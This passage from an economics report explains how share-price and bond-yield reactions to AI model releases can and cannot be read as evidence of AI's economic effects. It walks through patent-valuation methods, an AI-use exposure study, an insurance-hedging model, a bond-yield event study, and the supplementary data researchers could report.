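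Rising share prices are no easier to interpret. When companies whose staff were exposed to AI gained value after ChatGPT's release, part of the gain may have been a transfer from employees who would lose pay or jobs.

### Only surprises move prices

Even for a single company, a price move measures only the part of an effect that investors had not expected. Suppose a company is worth 100 without a new AI model and 110 with it, and investors think the model has an 80% chance of arriving. Investors would then value the company at 108. If the model arrives, the shares rise by 1.9%, although the model has made the company 10% more valuable. If it does not arrive, they fall by 7.4%.

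A company's shares can fall on the release of an AI model that makes the company more productive, if investors had expected a better model. To measure the release's full effect, a researcher has to know what investors expected beforehand, which nobody publishes.

### The precedent of patents

Economists have dealt with this problem before, when estimating what patents are worth. Kogan and three co-authors (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, measured how American companies' shares moved when the patent office granted them patents between 1926 and 2010. In simplified form, the value of a patent is:

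value = (return due to the patent × company's market value) / (1 − expected chance of approval)

Suppose a company worth $10 billion receives a patent and its shares rise by 0.5%. Most of that rise is ordinary noise. If a researcher attributes a 0.05% rise to the patent, the news added $5 million to the company's market value. If investors had already given the application a 50% chance of approval, the patent is worth $10 million, because the share price already included half its value.

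The calculation assumes that other news does not arrive systematically on the days when patents are granted. The researcher also has to assume how much of a typical share-price move is noise, and how likely investors thought approval was. The method assumes that a patent never has a negative value, which helps to separate its value from the noise. If a company receives several patents on one day, the method divides the gain equally among them.

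The estimates look sensible, since patents estimated to be worth more later received more citations from other patents. But they measure what a patent is worth to its owner. Kogan and co-authors also found that innovation shifted business from some companies to others, so adding up owners' gains without subtracting competitors' losses would overstate the benefit to the economy. The total would also leave out any gains to customers.

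AI releases fit these assumptions less well. The patent study could average out noise over more than a million grants, but there have been only a few dozen major model releases. The study also used the share price of the company that owned each patent, whereas researchers studying a new Claude model observe its effect on companies other than Anthropic, which owns it. That effect may be positive or negative, so researchers can't assume it is never below zero.

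### From share prices to programmers' productivity

According to Borri and colleagues, *The macroeconomic effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab, 2026) estimates how much investors expect AI to raise software engineers' productivity, based on how much companies' share returns move with an index of AI shares.

A simple version of such an inference compares two companies, each worth $1 billion. One spends $20 million a year on programmers and the other employs none. All the figures in this example are invented.

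| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The index of AI shares rises on news about AI | +50% |
| For each 1% rise in the index, the company with programmers gains more than the other by | 0.06% |
| Its extra gain is 0.06 × 50% | 3%, or $30m |
| Its programmers' future pay is worth 20/0.09 today | $222m |
| Investors therefore expect AI to cut the cost of programming by 30/222 | 13.5% |
| The same spending buys 1/(1 − 0.135) times as much programming | 15.6% more |
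| If programming makes up 2% of all costs in the economy, total output rises by about 0.135 × 2% | 0.27% |

This approach is attractive because share prices include expectations about future AI models, which no study of current users can measure. But the answer depends heavily on who keeps the savings. If the company has to pass half of them on to its customers, the $30 million is only half of the total savings, and AI must be cutting the cost of programming by 27%.

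The problem is worse for companies that sell software, because cheaper programming also helps their competitors. Suppose the shares of a software company also worth $1 billion, with the same $20 million of programmers' pay, fall by 10% relative to those of the company without programmers. The same arithmetic would imply that AI had made programming 45% more expensive. In the winter of 2026, a researcher who applied this arithmetic to the software industry might have concluded that investors expected AI to make programmers less productive, when many were selling because they feared AI would make programmers more productive.

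A researcher must therefore separate a company's use of programmers from what it sells, just as the study of ChatGPT's release had to separate labour exposure from product exposure. Comparing banks or retailers that employ different numbers of programmers would be safer than comparing software companies with other companies. Even then, the companies with more programmers may be gaining from AI because they have better data or managers.

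The 15.6% in the example can be checked against the gains that Demirer and colleagues measured directly, which were 180% more saved code changes but only 30% more software releases. Releases are the better comparison because an investor cares about the software a company can sell or use. The 15.6% would be plausible next to the 30%, particularly if not all programmers use the tools, but would look far too low next to the 180%.

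### Shares that move with AI use

Borri and colleagues do not rely on any single announcement. They use data on requests to AI models through OpenRouter, the marketplace for software developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. For each week, they combine the growth in tokens, spending and users into one index of AI use. They then estimate how each share moves with that index, using the previous 13 weeks:

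R = α + β₁A + β₂M + error

R is the share's return, A is the index of AI use, M is the market's return and β₁ is the share's AI exposure. Each week, the study sorted about 3,400 American shares into five groups by exposure and recorded the groups' returns over the following week.

Over 108 weeks, the most exposed group beat the least exposed by an average of 0.604 percentage points a week, or about 31 percentage points a year without compounding. Adjusting for company size, recent price trends and other characteristics that tend to affect returns reduces the weekly gap only to 0.526 points. Counting small companies as much as large ones roughly halves the gap, to 0.293 points.

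The gap was wider around the release of new models. Over the five trading days after 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after the same adjustments. The adjusted figure is only borderline statistically significant. Prices began to move before the releases, so a short window that starts on the release date misses part of the reaction.

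Borri and colleagues consider two explanations. Investors may require a higher return from the exposed shares because these shares fall if AI spreads more slowly than expected, when many investors may also lose money on other AI investments. Alternatively, AI may have spread faster than investors expected, so they kept raising their cash flow estimates for companies that benefit from AI and lowering them for companies that it displaces.

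The timing of the gains fits both explanations. Without the weeks that contain a major release, the gap is 34.3 basis points. If the 29 releases fell in different weeks, those weeks made up about a quarter of the sample but produced nearly 60% of the total gap. This looks like investors revising their expectations when they learn something. But a risky share may also earn much of its reward for risk when uncertainty is resolved, and a model release resolves some. Borri and colleagues see the gap in the other weeks as a sign that release news does not explain the whole gap. That does not prove that risk is responsible, because investors also learn about AI from company results, new contracts and growing use.

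The size of the gap is a reason to doubt that risk explains all of it. By a rough calculation, the yearly gap was about twice its volatility. For the American share market, the extra return over safe investments has historically been less than half its volatility. If investors had demanded that much reward for the risk of AI, few other investments would have been worth holding.

A sample of just over two years is too short to show whether the gap is a reward for risk or the result of a run of good news. Because of chance alone, the true average gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 53% a year. The sample also covers only one phase of AI's history, when use grew almost without interruption, and Borri and colleagues warn that their estimates describe an early, fast-moving period. Separating the two explanations requires some bad years, when the exposed shares should do badly. In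 China, where AI use has also grown quickly, the gap was slightly negative, though statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The exposures are imprecise because 13 weekly returns are few for estimating three coefficients. Among large American companies, the advertising-software company AppLovin had the highest average exposure and the vaccine maker Moderna the lowest. AMD, which sells AI chips, was near the bottom. Some of these rankings may reflect real links that are not obvious, and some are probably due to chance. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are more likely than most to be programmers.

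The results are of little use for judging the software industry, because the average exposure of high-technology companies was close to zero, while retailers had the highest exposure of any industry. The study also compares shares with one another, so a gap of 1.7% could mean that AI made some companies more valuable, others less valuable, or both. The gap therefore doesn't measure a gain or loss for the economy.

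Borri and colleagues infer each occupation's exposure by averaging across the industries that employ people in it. Occupations that involve a lot of persuasion, instruction and other dealings with people have higher exposures. This may mean that AI will make workers in these occupations more valuable. But the measure comes from their employers' share prices, which would also rise if the employers expected to need fewer of these workers.

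### Paying for insurance

All these calculations assume that investors buy a share for the cash it is likely to pay, but investors may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income. *Hedging the Singularity* models a case in which AI suddenly displaces workers. Total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes a quarter less. At the model's level of risk aversion, an extra dollar is then worth (1/0.75)⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to the household as before.

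A one-year example in which that event has a 10% chance of happening shows how this makes share prices differ from expected profits. The shares and their payments are invented, and the example leaves out interest.

| | Payment if the investor keeps their income (90%) | Payment if AI displaces it (10%) | Expected payment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 90 | 190 | 100 | 116 |
| Software share | 105 | 55 | 100 | 92 |

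Investors expect the same payment from both shares but pay 26% more for the AI share, because it pays more when they need the money most. A researcher who treated prices as forecasts would wrongly conclude that investors expect the AI company to earn 26% more.

The effect depends on ordinary investors being unable to buy much of the AI industry. Founders, employees and early investors own much of the most valuable equity, and some AI companies have not been founded yet. If households could buy shares in all these companies, they could insure themselves properly and would have little reason to pay extra for the few AI shares on the stock market. So if a large private developer listed on the stock market, the premium on other AI shares should shrink.

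The risk of human extinction also makes the insurance less valuable, because no payment helps afterwards.

No one has shown that many investors think this way. *Hedging the Singularity* cites the high valuations of AI shares as evidence, but high expected profits would explain them too. AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In a preface, Chen says that a result about whether households would block AI development is wrong as stated, though the error does not affect the argument about share prices.

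The insurance theory also seems to conflict with Borri and colleagues' results. Under the theory, investors should accept lower returns on shares that protect them against AI, but the shares that rose with AI use earned higher returns. The theory and the results can both be true if AI progressed faster than investors expected, or if demand for insurance was growing, which would raise share prices at first and lower returns later. Shares that move with AI use on OpenRouter also may not protect anyone against losing their job.

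Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, measure how far a share's price is above an estimate of its value based on cash flows and risk. If the gap is large, investors may have made a mistake or the estimate may have left something out, and the price cannot show which. Economists call this the joint-test problem. Because of it, Wang and Chen want several kinds of evidence before anyone calls part of the AI market a bubble. A researcher who calls a fall in software shares an overreaction has the same problem.

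### What bond yields add

A government bond pays a fixed amount whatever happens to company profits, so any change in its price must come from how investors value future money. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) therefore studied American government bonds around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

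Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation does not explain the result. As in Borri and colleagues' study, the movement began before the release date. Outside experts had access to at least some of the models before the public did.

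Thirty releases is a small sample, and interest rates also respond to much other news. So Andrews and Farboodi compared the changes with those around randomly chosen dates in the same calendar year, and found that chance would seldom produce declines as large at many maturities. The pattern did not depend on any three releases. It also held, though sometimes less clearly, when they accounted for economic news and market volatility.

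They then used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. A release counted as good news if forecasters afterwards expected artificial general intelligence to arrive sooner. Yields clearly fell only around the good-news releases. Yields did not rise around the other releases, possibly because even those raised expectations of AI progress on other forecasting questions.

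The direction is surprising. If AI is going to make people much richer, they have less reason to save today, and interest rates should rise. They should also rise if investors fear that AI will kill everyone, since there is no point in saving for a future they will not see. In a simple economic model:

real yield ≈ impatience + (risk aversion × expected consumption growth) + chance of an extreme outcome − allowance for uncertainty

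With a risk aversion of two, a fall in yields of 0.098 percentage points implies that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points. Or they may have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty played little part.

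Bond yields can also fall when investors expect faster growth. If AI's gains go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, their demand for safe bonds pushes yields down. Ordinary households that hold bonds may expect to consume less even as the economy grows. Or AI may improve the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that labour-market disruption might explain lower expected consumption growth, but said the actual reason was unclear.

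Andrews and Farboodi also cite a study by Björkegren that found yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This difference might fit the explanations based on who receives the gains, because a closed model earns money for its owner while anyone can run an open-weight one. But the comparison divides an already small number of events into even smaller groups.

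The simple model is also implausible if the effects are permanent. Thirty declines of 0.049 points would lower expected yearly consumption growth by about 1.5 points and yields by about three points. Yields were not three points lower at the end of 2025 than when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other forces may have pushed them up, but it seems more likely that the effects faded after a few weeks or that the model gives the wrong interpretation of them.

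The fall in yields makes it harder to explain software shares' reaction to AI releases by interest rates. If the return investors require from the hypothetical company at the start of this report dropped from 9% to 8.9%, its value would rise by about 2%. When software shares fall after a new model is released despite lower yields, investors must have become more pessimistic about the companies' cash flows, demanded a higher return for the risk of holding these particular shares, or sold for reasons unrelated to either.

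The bond study is therefore good evidence that investors take AI's effect on the whole economy seriously. It is much weaker evidence of what they expect that effect to be, because the same fall in yields is consistent with either slower growth or faster growth that mainly benefits the rich.

### What to report beside a price move

Researchers who use a fall in software shares as evidence about the economy should also report profit forecasts, the prices customers pay, the quantities they use and the revenue of private AI developers. These figures can distinguish between the cases in the first table, which all had the same effect on share prices.

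| What happens | Prices charged by software companies | Use of their software | Private developers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers cut prices | Fall | Steady or higher | Little change |
| Customers switch to an AI developer | Little change at first | Falls | Rises strongly |
| Customers build the software themselves | Little change at first | Falls | Rises a little, from coding tools |
| Suppliers spend more on computing power | Little change | Steady | Rises if they buy AI models |

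Profit forecasts should cover fixed calendar years rather than the next twelve months. The researcher should report forecasts made before the announcement and several months after it, to show whether a threat to next year's sales is becoming real.

The prices customers pay are harder to obtain, since large customers negotiate discounts that suppliers do not publish. Net revenue retention could fall because of lower prices or fewer seats, so data on the number of seats and the average payment per seat are needed to tell which. If the payment per seat falls while the number of seats does not, customers are probably gaining much of what shareholders lose.

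Revenue can be a poor guide to how much AI people use. Suppose the price of an AI task falls by 90% and customers order 15 times as many. The developer's revenue rises by only 50%. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates American AI production in a way that addresses this problem. It counts both running models and the research and training behind them, and uses the prices developers charge for access to adjust for improvements in quality.

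Even with a good measure of AI production, a researcher needs to know what customers produced with the AI to measure its benefits. A customer may pay $1 for a task that used to cost $100, or may run thousands of tasks that turn out to be useless.

The revenue of private AI developers can show where some of the software companies' lost sales have gone, but only part of that revenue is a gain for the economy. Developers spend a lot on computing power, and some of their revenue does not come from software budgets. They also sell models to software companies, which pass the cost on to their own customers. A researcher who added the two industries' revenues together would count these model sales twice.
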